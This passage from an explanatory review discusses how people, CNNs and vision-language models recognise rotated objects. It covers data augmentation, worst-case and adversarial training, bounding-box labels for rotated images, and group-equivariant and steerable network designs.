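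Ollikka and colleagues avoided most of this repetition. They used one object from each of 51 ImageNet classes, and in the timed test each person saw each object in only one pose. Each picture appeared for 40 milliseconds for half of the 24 participants and 150 milliseconds for the other half, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise. The person then chose between two labels. Everyone later saw the same pictures again with no time limit.

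The five networks that worked from images alone included both CNNs and vision transformers, with up to 3.6 billion training images. The researchers also tested seven vision-language models. Here are the main results:

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
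| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

When people saw images for only 40 milliseconds, they recognised rotated objects about as well as the image-only networks did. The short viewing time also made them worse at recognising upright objects, so rotation lowered their accuracy by only 20 points, compared with more than 32 for the networks. After a correction for guessing between two labels, people recognised about 80% of upright objects and 40% of rotated ones, a loss of half. The networks went from 99% to 34%, a loss of about two-thirds, so people still tolerated rotation somewhat better.

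The objects looked artificial and had no background, which might have confused networks trained on photographs. To check, the researchers turned the objects just 10 degrees from their usual position. The networks scored between 91% and 100%, so they could recognise computer-generated objects well enough, and larger rotations caused most of the drop in accuracy.

#### How much the choice of poses matters

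Nearly half the rotated pictures were ones that Noisy Student had labelled incorrectly. In a random set of poses it would have failed on only about 14.5%. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the pictures that Noisy Student had labelled correctly and 54.2% on the others. If the pictures had matched its usual failure rate, their combined score would have been about

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% = 76.3%

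This is nine points higher than the reported average of 67.1%, but still more than 20 points below people with unlimited time, so the selection of pictures explains only part of the gap. The researchers left Noisy Student out of the comparison because they had used it to choose the pictures. It would probably have done better than the other five networks on random poses.

The choice of wrong labels may have made the test harder for networks too. Noisy Student had usually given these labels a high probability, so similar networks were probably prone to choosing them. People might have found other alternatives more confusing, such as objects with the same overall shape.

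#### Different mistakes

People did about equally well on the pictures that Noisy Student got right and the ones it got wrong, while the five networks did much worse on the ones it got wrong. The networks' errors were also more consistent with each other than with those of people who had 40 milliseconds to look. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that these networks don't describe people well, even when people have very little time to look.

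Guessing makes this conclusion less certain. If two people recognise the same 40% of pictures and choose at random between the two labels for the rest, each will be right about 70% of the time, close to the real score at 40 milliseconds. They will both be right or both be wrong on about 70% of pictures, compared with 58% expected by chance. Their error consistency is then 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29, even though they recognised exactly the same pictures. Some of the apparent difference between people and networks could come from random guessing.

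All five networks labelled one rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs looked like matches. Most people chose the correct label, since the whole object looked nothing like a matchstick. People had more trouble than the networks with jellyfish, which can have the same outline as a lampshade. The networks may have recognised the jellyfish by their markings. The researchers interpret these errors as a sign that people depend more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. However, they chose the examples after seeing the results and did not vary shape and texture separately.

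Surface details are unlikely to be the networks' only problem. *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports tests with objects drawn as clouds of points, which have no surface texture. People still did better than the networks in an experiment that included upside-down objects.

#### The exception

Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost as accurate as people with unlimited time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close behind at 96.6%. The other vision-language models varied widely in accuracy. GPT-4o did better than any of the image-only networks, while Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, at 45.8%. The ranking covers only models available by 2024.

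Ollikka and colleagues offer several possible reasons for Gemini's success. A vision-language model reads the two labels along with the picture, so it may be able to check which label fits, as a person can. The image-only networks scored all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and the researchers then compared the scores of the two labels in question. Gemini may also have trained on more pictures of rotated objects. It might have seen the test objects themselves, since the researchers had downloaded them from a public website. Too little is known about its training to decide between these explanations.

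### Does a brief, masked view make the comparison fair?

The researchers disagree about what people should be allowed to do in a comparison with networks. A standard CNN processes an image in a single pass, but the brain also sends signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones (feedback), and people can move their eyes to different parts of an object. Geirhos and colleagues and Al-Tahan and colleagues used short views and masks to limit feedback and eye movements, to test whether people still do better than networks when both have roughly one pass.

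The objection is that the extra steps may be what makes people good at recognising rotated objects. People gained almost 19 points on such objects when Ollikka and colleagues increased the viewing time from 40 to 150 milliseconds, and another 10 or so with unlimited time. If networks match people in a test without that extra time, the result applies only to people who can't use all their abilities.

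The 2021 study found that models were catching up with people, while Ollikka and colleagues found that a large gap remained. Ollikka and colleagues attribute this apparent contradiction partly to viewing time and partly to the images, since most of the 2021 distortions changed local details such as texture or sharpness. The second reason doesn't apply to the 2021 rotation experiment, which rotated whole photographs. For rotation, the more relevant differences are viewing time, whether the rotation was in the image plane or in depth, and the selection of poses that had fooled a network.

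A 200-millisecond view doesn't clearly restrict people to a single pass either. Ollikka and colleagues cite some evidence suggesting that feedback within the visual system begins after about 80 milliseconds, which would be well before the mask appears. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) reports that feedback has the greatest influence on perception unless a view lasts less than 20 milliseconds. That experiment used a tilt illusion instead of objects, so the exact figure may not apply here, but the result adds to the doubt that a mask after 200 milliseconds makes human vision work like a standard CNN.

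When viewing time is cut to 40 milliseconds, the mask may interrupt more than feedback. The brain's signals are noisy, and some details reach the visual areas later than others, so people can gather more evidence from a longer view. Even upright objects became harder to recognise at 40 milliseconds. People recognised rotated objects better by 150 milliseconds, but they could have used the extra time for feedback, for gathering evidence or for both. The improvement came too early to depend much on eye movements or on signals from brain areas outside the visual system, which probably contribute only after about 150 milliseconds.

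The further improvement with unlimited time is harder to explain because several things changed at once. There was no mask, the two labels were visible from the start, and people had already seen the same pictures in the timed test. They took an average of two seconds to answer. Ollikka and colleagues expected that having seen the pictures before would make little difference because the untimed task was so easy. That may be right, but the comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds is easier to interpret because only the viewing time differed.

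It is also not obvious how to convert milliseconds into layers of a network. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) describes an experiment with VGGT, a network without feedback. The researchers found the first layer at which VGGT could solve each problem about three-dimensional shape. People took about 3.2 seconds on the problems that VGGT solved in its early layers, and up to 4.2 seconds on those that needed later ones. The correlation between layer and human response time was 0.80.

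This suggests that a network with many layers may be able to do in one pass some of the work that people need extra time for. If so, giving people longer doesn't necessarily make the comparison unfair. But the correlation could also arise because some problems are harder for any observer, and it doesn't show that VGGT and people solve them in the same way.

The right viewing time depends on the purpose of the comparison. Testing whether a CNN is a good model of the first moments of human vision requires short views, and the test should compare errors as well as accuracy. A 200-millisecond limit makes little sense for deciding whether software can replace a person who sorts photographs at a desk, because that person would never work under it. A time limit is realistic when comparing software with a driver who has only a glance at an overturned bicycle, but a mask is not, because nothing in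 the street erases the image immediately afterwards.

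## How training data decides which changes a network tolerates

Rotation makes some kinds of object much harder for a CNN to recognise and hardly affects others. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, turned ImageNet's photographs by 90 degrees and tested GoogLeNet on them. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Group | Change in accuracy |
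|---|---|
| Vehicles | −55% |
| Buildings | −50% |
| Hoofed mammals | −45% |
| Aquatic birds | −39% |
| Invertebrates | −4% |

These scores are for whole groups, so mistaking an ambulance for a minivan doesn't count as an error. The network was mistaking sideways vehicles for things that aren't vehicles.

The same filters processed every photograph, so convolution's lack of rotation invariance can't explain on its own why rotation impaired recognition of vehicles so much more than recognition of invertebrates. Alsallakh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training photographs, where the invertebrates appeared at many angles but most of the hoofed mammals and aquatic birds were in the same pose.

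A second test, which removed the colour from the images, supports this explanation. Accuracy fell by 60% for fruits and 43% for vegetables, but by only 3% for wheeled vehicles, which came in many colours in the training set. It fell by 84% for lifeboats, which did not vary as much in colour. GoogLeNet therefore still recognised wheeled vehicles well after a change in colour, which varied in training, but did badly after a change in orientation, which hardly varied.

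The evidence is only correlational, because nobody changed the training photographs to test the effect. Invertebrates also differ from vehicles in other ways. Starfish and jellyfish are roughly round, and Alsallakh and colleagues found that recognition held up well under rotation for round objects such as balls and flowers, and for zebras and other things with a distinctive texture. A sideways car usually comes with a sideways road and horizon, whereas a close-up of a beetle on a leaf may have no obvious right way up. The scoring may also have contributed to the difference, since a wrong answer is more likely to fall within the correct group if that group is large.

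### Giving some classes more angles than others

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effect of training data, using handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated every training image by a random angle, but the number of images per class ranged from 4,828 down to five. A network could have learned from the large classes that the angle doesn't matter and applied this to the small ones. The researchers made 30 such training sets and changed which characters were common each time, so the results can't be due to some characters being easier to rotate.

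They measured how much a network's probabilities changed when an image was rotated. If *p* is the list of probabilities for the original image and *q* the list for the rotated one, the change is

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two lists of label probabilities is 0 when the lists are identical. If rotation changes the probabilities of two labels from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 log(1.5) + 0.1 log(0.25), or about 0.23.

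The smaller the class, the more its probabilities changed. Small classes had fewer original characters and fewer angles, so Zhou and colleagues ran another test in which every class had the same number of originals and the larger classes differed only in having more rotated copies. The pattern remained, so the variety of angles was largely responsible. Showing the network the small classes more often helped a little, but repeating the same five pictures doesn't add new angles.

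Characters are much simpler than photographs, but this result makes it more likely that the poses in ImageNet caused at least part of the difference between vehicles and invertebrates. It also suggests that networks don't readily apply what they learn about rotation from one class to other classes.

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, found an even worse failure with faces. They trained AlexNet to identify people from photographs, showing some people both upright and rotated and the rest only upright. They then tested it on rotated photographs of the people it had seen only upright. Increasing the number of people shown rotated in training raised accuracy on this test by only a few percent. Tolerance of blur transferred between people much more easily.

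When only a few people appeared rotated in training, the network identified rotated photographs of them almost perfectly, but it relied on the rotation rather than the face. If only one person appears upside down, the network can identify that person from the orientation alone. The network mostly misidentified rotated photographs of other people as one of the few who had appeared rotated in training, which confirmed that it was using this shortcut. Adding rotated pictures of only some classes can therefore teach a network to treat rotation as a clue to the label.

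*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results with computer-generated objects. In one experiment, networks learned to tell 50 aircraft apart. Between 10 and 40 of them appeared in every orientation, including rotations in depth, and the others only in a narrow range. The more aircraft the networks saw in every orientation, the better they recognised the others in new ones. The researchers kept the total number of images constant, so this was not just an effect of more training data. A vision transformer behaved the same way as the CNNs.

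The improvement appeared only for new views that were image-plane rotations of familiar ones. This makes sense because rotating a familiar view of an aircraft shows the same surfaces. A view from below may show parts that are missing from the network's training images of that aircraft, and images of other aircraft can't supply them.

It isn't clear why tolerance of image-plane rotation spread between aircraft but hardly at all between faces. The aircraft appeared at a continuous range of angles, in 4,000 images each, while the faces were rotated only by 90 or 180 degrees. The greater variety of angles may have made it harder for the networks to treat tilted aircraft as a special case. Nobody has tested this by training networks on faces and aircraft rotated by the same set of angles.

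### Training can also reduce rotation invariance

A network that sees mostly upright photographs may become less invariant to rotation than it was before training. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared trained and untrained versions of ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They took the list of numbers that each network produces just before it assigns labels, and measured the distance *d* between the lists for an image and its altered copy. They then compared this with *b*, the distance between the lists for two randomly chosen images:

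invariance = (b − d) / b

If two random images are 0.8 apart and an image is 0.2 from its rotated copy, the invariance is 0.75. A perfectly invariant network would score 1.

Training on ImageNet made the networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation. The untrained networks had random weights and couldn't recognise anything, so their greater invariance to rotation was of no practical use. When nearly every training photograph is upright, the difference between horizontal and vertical edges helps to identify objects, so training doesn't encourage a network to ignore it.

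Bouchacourt and colleagues found that neither the choice between a CNN and a transformer nor standard data augmentation (training on altered copies of the training images) had much effect on most kinds of invariance. They concluded that the photographs themselves were the main source of invariance. They also looked for transformations that make one photograph more like another with the same label, and found that the most important ones differed from class to class. This agrees with the finding that GoogLeNet tolerated rotation in some classes and loss of colour in others.

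Cars and ships in aerial photographs can point in any direction. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) describes a network that was designed to be approximately equivariant to rotation but was free to become less so. Edixhoven and colleagues had found that such networks become less equivariant when they learn to classify ordinary images, but this one became more equivariant when trained on aerial photographs. The photographs may not fully explain the difference, because the tasks also differed, and drawing boxes around objects needs equivariance more than naming them does.

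Training on objects that point in every direction doesn't guarantee complete tolerance of rotation either. RTMDet, an ordinary detector tested in the same work, lost accuracy on aerial photographs even when they were rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, which doesn't remove or blur any part of the image.

### Adding rotated pictures

If upright photographs cause the problem, rotating some of them during training is an obvious remedy. Jérémie and Perrinet tried this with VGG-16, which they retrained to report whether a picture contained an animal. They retrained two versions on unaltered pictures, updating every layer in one and only the last layer in the other. They retrained two more on randomly altered pictures, using flips, rotations and greyscale conversion for one and a standard package of 16 kinds of alteration for the other.

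All four were between 95% and 97% accurate on upright pictures, but only the two trained on altered pictures stayed accurate at every angle. The one that used the standard package averaged 91% across angles, four points below its upright score. The original VGG-16 had lost 14 points under random rotation.

For the two versions trained on altered pictures, the researchers retrained only the last layer. The filters learned from ImageNet must therefore already have responded differently to tilted animals than to other things, and the last layer only had to learn which responses indicated an animal. This approach won't necessarily work for harder tasks, such as telling one breed of dog from another. It also needs enough layers. When the researchers removed eight of the network's 13 convolutional layers and retrained it, average accuracy across angles was only 73%.

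Training on the altered pictures may have lowered performance. On a separate set of photographs, the version trained with the standard package scored 88%, compared with 94% for the version whose last layer had learned from unaltered pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues set a more demanding test, with 1,000 labels and a search for the worst rotation and shift of each image. They trained one ResNet-50 in the usual way and another on images that they rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted at random. A third used a method called worst-of-10 training:

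| Training | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst rotation and shift | Worst rotation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% | 44.98% |
| Random alterations | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% | 47.25% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% | 61.06% |

Training on randomly altered images raised accuracy on such images by about five points, but raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten. The network then did better on randomly altered images than on unaltered ones. Almost every picture it had trained on was tilted and shifted, with black areas at the edges, so an intact upright photograph may have been unusual to it.

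The same method worked far better on small images, raising worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.0% to 95.8% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Random augmentation can therefore help much less on ordinary photographs than results from a small, simple dataset suggest.

### Training on the worst of ten

Random augmentation often uses angles that the network already handles, so worst-of-10 training concentrates on the difficult ones. Each time an image is used for training, the computer tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift, as in the worst-of-10 search described earlier, and adjusts the filters using only the version with the highest loss.

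In symbols, with *w* for the network's weights and *T₁* to *T₁₀* for the ten transformations drawn for an image, training looks for the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ L(Tⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢ; w)

Ordinary augmentation has the same formula without the maximum, and with a single random transformation for each image.

Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph under 10% of the permitted combinations. Random augmentation has a 10% chance of picking one of these each time the photograph comes up, while ten random draws have a 65% chance of including at least one. An error usually has a higher loss than a correct answer, so training on the draw with the highest loss exposes the network to its errors several times as often.

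Training takes about six times as long. Normally the computer runs the network forwards once for each image to get the loss, and backwards once to work out how to adjust the filters. Here it runs the network forwards ten times and backwards once, which makes 11 passes instead of two, if forward and backward passes take equally long. A full grid search would find worse transformations, but Engstrom and colleagues estimate that it could make training 100 or even 1,000 times slower. Gradient search would be faster, but it is too poor at finding harmful rotations to help much.

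Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without changing accuracy on unaltered photographs. It isn't clear why it avoided the ten-point loss that random alterations caused. The network still got nearly a quarter of all photographs right when they were unaltered but wrong under at least one combination of rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues tested it only within 30 degrees of upright, so the figures don't show how accurate it would be on a photograph turned on its side. Using the trained network's most common label across several altered copies of each image raised worst-case accuracy slightly further, to 56%.

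### Robustness to one change rarely brings robustness to another

All these methods depend on knowing which change to expect. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues examined what happens when the images change in a different way. They trained a separate network, similar to ResNet-50, on each of several kinds of image, including rotated, blurred, low-contrast and noisy ones. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. The human advantage on rotated photographs therefore disappeared once a network had trained on them, although the training used the same four angles as the test.

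Training a network on one distortion improved its performance on others in only a few cases, and made it worse on some. Two of the distortions were kinds of visual noise that look much alike to people. One turns scattered pixels black or white, and the other changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other. A network trained on eight distortions at once did well on all eight, but scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise left out of its training, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

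Adversarial training might seem a better candidate for general robustness, because it prepares a network for harmful changes instead of random ones. In its usual form, the computer searches for tiny changes to the pixel values that increase the loss, and trains the network on the altered image. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this also protects against rotations and shifts:

| Images and training | Unaltered | Worst rotation | Worst shift | Worst rotation and shift |
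|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 71.0% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7% | 72.0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.2% | 21.0% | 59.0% | 6.0% |

Adversarial training made almost no difference to how well networks handled rotation. On CIFAR-10, the standard and adversarially trained networks both kept about 26% of their original accuracy at the worst angle. The sharp fall on MNIST came from shifts, alone or combined with rotation. Both datasets contain small images, and Engstrom and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks on ImageNet.

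In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The more a network had trained against tiny pixel changes, the worse it handled random changes large enough to see. The 50% loss after a quarter turn, mentioned earlier, was the most striking case. The networks did become more like people in that they relied more on shape and less on texture. This evidently didn't help them with rotation, perhaps because a shape that a network has only learned upright is also unfamiliar on its side.

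*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, for one artificial task, robustness to pixel changes is nearly incompatible with robustness to rotations and shifts. In simplified form, the task is to sort grids of numbers into two classes. One number in each grid is a strong clue, usually close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The rest are weak clues, reliable only when the classifier combines many of them.

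Small changes to every number can reverse the faint clues but not the strong one, so a classifier that resists pixel changes must rely on the strong clue. But a shift of up to three places in each direction can move that clue to any of 7 × 7 = 49 positions, where it is hidden among the faint ones. To resist shifts, the classifier must ignore all 49 positions and use the faint clues elsewhere, which makes it vulnerable to pixel changes.

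The proof shows how training against one kind of change can push a classifier towards features that are vulnerable to another. It doesn't show that a network for photographs has to choose between the two kinds of robustness, because photographs, unlike the data in the proof, contain many strong clues. A rotated dog, for example, still has its fur and ears.

### Larger training sets

Training on many more photographs has brought much broader gains than training on particular distortions. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of the training set affected robustness across their 17 sets of altered images more than anything else they compared. Ordinary CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on about one million. Several networks trained without labels differed little from those trained with labels. One family, SimCLR, did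 better on noise and low contrast, but networks trained with labels on similarly altered images did just as well, so the altered training images explained the advantage.

These gains are averages over many kinds of change. One reason a larger collection might help with rotation in particular is that it contains more tilted objects, even if they are just as rare. ImageNet has about 1,200 training photographs per class. If 1% of the cars in them were on their sides, a network would train on 12 sideways cars. With a collection 300 times as large, it would train on 3,600. Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that this number matters as well as the percentage. They rotated every image in every class, and the network still became more invariant to rotation for large classes than for small ones.

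Second, the builders of large systems often use more augmentation as well. Noisy Student's training included artificially rotated pictures, so we can't attribute its success to size alone.

A large training set may not make a network tolerate rotation if its images vary too little in orientation. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of images, but it still did much worse in the tests from *What DINO saw* when images were rotated by a quarter turn.

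Image matchers find the same points in two photographs of a place and use them to work out how the camera moved between them. According to *Who Handles Orientation?* (2026), rotation lowered the score of SuperGlue, an older matcher trained on a small dataset, by 52 points on one standard test. A newer matcher lost only two points, even though its designers had not rotated its training pictures.

The newer matcher did less well on harder tests. On pairs of photographs that are unusually difficult to match, its score fell from 68.7 to 50.0 when the pictures were rotated, while the score of a version trained on rotated pictures fell from 71.2 to 62.8. On another test, in which arbitrary rotations are normal, the first version scored 18.8 and the version trained on rotated pictures scored 42.4. Training on rotated pictures slightly reduced accuracy on upright photographs in the standard tests.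 The older and newer matchers also differ in design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. But the results for the two versions of the newer matcher show that training on rotated pictures can still help a great deal when a test is hard enough.

### Detectors that draw boxes

Rotation also harms networks that have to locate objects. *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector called RetinaNet on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The score was average precision (AP), which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false boxes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is a large enough fraction of the total area the two cover, and AP is averaged over several such thresholds, from loose to strict. AP fell from 39.3 on upright photographs to 29.2 on those rotated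 by around 30 degrees.

Rotating the training pictures ought to help, but it creates a problem with the labels. Each box has to be redrawn, and the training data usually contain only the original box and not the outline of the object inside it. The common solution is to rotate the box along with the picture and draw a new upright box around its four corners. For a box of width *w* and height *h* rotated by *θ* (up to 90 degrees), the new box measures

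w cos θ + h sin θ across and w sin θ + h cos θ down

A 100 by 40 box rotated by 45 degrees therefore becomes about 99 by 99. This is certain to contain the object but is often much too large, because few objects reach into the corners of their boxes. If the object is an ellipse that just fills the original box, its true box after rotation measures

√(w² cos² θ + h² sin² θ) across and √(w² sin² θ + h² cos² θ) down

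At 45 degrees, the correct box's width and height are both √5,800, or about 76. The correct box lies entirely inside the large one, so their overlap is 5,800 / 9,800, or 0.59. A detector that learned to reproduce the large box perfectly would pass a test that required an overlap of 0.5 and fail one that required 0.75. Even at ten degrees, the overlap for this ellipse is only about 0.71.

The original box alone doesn't determine the new one, which also depends on how the object fills the original. A book that fills the whole 100 by 40 box needs a 99 by 99 box after the rotation. A thin stick along one diagonal needs a box of about 42 by 99, and a stick along the other diagonal needs one of about 99 by 42.

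To find the best guess, Kalra and colleagues generated random shapes that touched all four sides of a box, rotated them, and searched for the single shape whose box after rotation would overlap theirs the most on average. They settled on an ellipse, which had an average overlap of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the usual method.

They also changed the training so that the detector would not learn too much from doubtful labels. Training normally corrects every difference between the predicted box and the label, but in their version it stops once the overlap reaches a threshold that depends on the angle. The threshold is 1 for an upright picture, about 0.87 at 5 degrees and 0.5 from 10 to 80 degrees. It then rises again, because a box rotated by exactly 90 degrees can be labeled without guessing. At most angles the detector only has to get the box roughly right, and it can apply what it has learned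 from nearly upright pictures about drawing tight boxes.

The table shows AP for four ways of training. The last one uses the actual outlines of the objects, which COCO provides but most datasets do not.

| Training | Upright | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotated pictures | 39.3 | 37.5 | 33.7 | 29.2 |
| Rotated, usual large boxes | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Rotated, ellipse boxes and adjusted training | 39.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 32.7 |
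| Rotated, boxes from true outlines | 39.7 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 34.1 |

With the usual boxes as labels, training on rotated pictures made the detector worse overall, even on rotated photographs. It found the tilted objects but drew boxes that were too big, because the boxes in its training labels were too big. When a box needed an overlap of only 0.5 to count, its score at 30 degrees was 46.3, slightly above the 45.4 of the detector that had never seen a rotated picture. When the required overlap was 0.75, it scored 10.9 and the other detector scored 30.4.

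A test of rotated training pictures with these labels could easily make rotation look useless even if it can help. *CAppleNet* (2026), which describes a detector for the stem and base of apples, notes that rotation is off by default in the Ultralytics version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. Turning it on, with angles of up to 15 degrees, lowered the main score from 0.921 to 0.912. That is a small difference from a single training run, and the pictures came from a fixed camera, so the detector had little chance to benefit from having seen other angles.

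Better labels recover only part of the loss. Even with boxes from the true outlines, RetinaNet scored 5.6 points lower at 30 degrees than on upright photographs. Kalra and colleagues drew their training angles from a bell curve centred on upright, with about two-thirds within 15 degrees, so the detector was trained on far fewer pictures at 30 degrees than near zero. More pictures at large angles might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not try other ways of choosing the angles.

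## Networks and inputs designed to handle rotation

Training on rotated pictures helps a network tolerate rotation but does not guarantee that it will. Researchers have tried to get closer to a guarantee by changing the network or the image it receives. Group-equivariant networks apply every filter at several orientations. Log-polar mapping redraws the image so that a rotation becomes a shift. Artificial mental rotation estimates how far a picture is tilted and turns it back before classifying it.

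### One filter at four orientations

A group-equivariant network learns each filter once and applies rotated copies of it. With four orientations, the first layer turns a learned 3×3 filter by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so nine learned numbers produce four maps. The four edge filters in the earlier worked example could all be rotated copies of a single filter.

A second-layer filter then needs a 3×3 grid of weights for each of those four maps, or 36 weights. To look for the same pattern a quarter turn further round, the network rotates all four grids and moves each one to the map for the next orientation. Let *F(y, s)* be the first-layer response at position *y* from the copy turned by *s* quarter turns, and let *k* be the second-layer filter. The response at position *x* of the copy turned by *r* quarter turns is

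G(x, r) = Σ_y Σ_s F(y, s) k(R⁻ʳ(y − x), s − r)

Orientation numbers wrap around, so 0 follows 3. Rotating the image by a quarter turn changes *F(y, s)* to *F(R⁻¹y, s − 1)*, and substituting this into the formula changes *G(x, r)* to *G(R⁻¹x, r − 1)*. Each map rotates with the image and shifts to the next orientation. Every later layer can follow the same rule, and the rectifier preserves this pattern because it acts on each number separately.

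In the earlier example, an ordinary second-layer filter gave 2 for an upright two-part shape and 0 after a quarter turn. With a copy of that filter at each of four orientations, the highest responses are (2, 0, 0, 0) for the upright shape and (0, 2, 0, 0) for the turned one. Taking the largest of the four gives 2 both times. As *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) explains, this works in general because rotation only changes which orientation holds which response, and a maximum doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. An average works too. Pooling over positions as well as orientations makes the output invariant to rotation. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) explains that a network labelling each pixel pools over orientations but keeps the positions, so the output turns with the image.

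Pooling over orientations should come late in the network. Cohen and Welling tested this on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary CNN had an error rate of 5.03%, a group-equivariant network that pooled over orientations after every layer had 3.21%, and one that pooled only at the end had 2.28%. Early pooling discards the direction of each edge, so a later layer that detects a shape made of two edges, one above the other, would respond to any two edges in those positions, whatever their directions.

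Carrying the orientations through the network takes more computation. Suppose an ordinary layer has 64 maps coming in and 64 going out, which takes 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. A group-equivariant layer with half as many filters has the same number of weights, 32 × 32 × 36. But it has 128 maps coming in and 128 going out, so it does four times as many multiplications at each position.

Cohen and Welling tested filter sharing across orientations on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, keeping the number of weights about equal in the networks they compared. Building quarter turns and mirror images into a 44-layer ResNet reduced its error rate from 9.45% to 6.46%. When both versions also trained on flipped and slightly shifted pictures, the reduction was from 5.61% to 4.94%. With a simpler network, quarter turns alone reduced the error rate from 9.44% to 8.84%, and adding mirror images reduced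 it to 7.59%, so most of that gain came from mirroring. Because the test photographs were upright, these results show that sharing filters helps a network learn from a limited number of pictures, but they don't measure how well it recognizes tilted ones.

### Angles between the quarter turns

As with images, only quarter turns map a filter's grid exactly onto itself. At other angles the rotated copies are approximate, so the equivariance is too. A hexagonal pixel grid would allow exact rotations in steps of 60 degrees, according to *Accelerated Rotation-Invariant Convolution for UAV Image Segmentation* (2025), but cameras and standard software use square grids.

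Finer rotation steps also produce more feature maps: a filter applied at 32 orientations produces 32. Networks usually limit this number by pooling over orientations after each convolution, which brings back the problem of early pooling.

Steerable networks avoid storing a separately interpolated filter for each angle. They build filters from simple wave patterns around a centre, such as cos(*mφ*) and sin(*mφ*), where *φ* is the direction from the centre and *m* is the number of waves in a full circle. Rotating such a pattern by *θ* only changes how much of each wave it contains:

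cos(m(φ − θ)) = cos(mθ) cos(mφ) + sin(mθ) sin(mφ)

For *m* = 1 and a rotation of 30 degrees, the new filter is 0.87 cos *φ* + 0.50 sin *φ*. This is exact for any angle as long as the filter is a smooth function. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, point out that the error returns when a computer samples the filter on a pixel grid. A 3×3 filter has only eight pixels around its centre, too few to capture a pattern with many waves, which then looks like a pattern with fewer. Weiler and Cesa therefore leave out such patterns near the centre and allow more of them further out. This reduces the error but also removes some fine detail from the filters.

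They also recommend relaxing the symmetry in later layers. A network can treat all rotations alike in its early layers and only mirror images alike after that, which is roughly the pattern InceptionV1 learned from ordinary photographs. Steerable networks of this kind did better than ordinary networks on several collections of small upright photographs, even when the ordinary networks were trained with strong augmentation.

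### Whether built-in symmetry still helps large networks

For several years these gains seemed limited to small datasets. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) notes that equivariant networks had not improved results on ImageNet or COCO, where the choice of augmentation and training method seemed to matter more. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that larger models, more data and better training increased the equivariance of ordinary networks more than the well-known design change of blurring before subsampling did. But the learned equivariance was weaker on new images than on training images, and weaker still on unfamiliar kinds of image.

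Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) later tested scale more directly in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, though with simulated three-dimensional objects instead of photographs. They trained transformers to predict how the objects would move as they fell and collided. For the same number of training calculations, a transformer with built-in rotation, shift and reflection symmetry had about half the prediction error of an ordinary one, even as that number grew a thousandfold. With little training data, the ordinary transformer did much worse, but it caught up when trained on rotated copies of the same data for thousands of rounds.

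The result may not carry over to photographs, because they have a usual way up, whereas the physics of a collision is the same in every direction. The comparison also counted calculations rather than training time. Two models with the same number of calculations could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the software for the equivariant model was less efficient.

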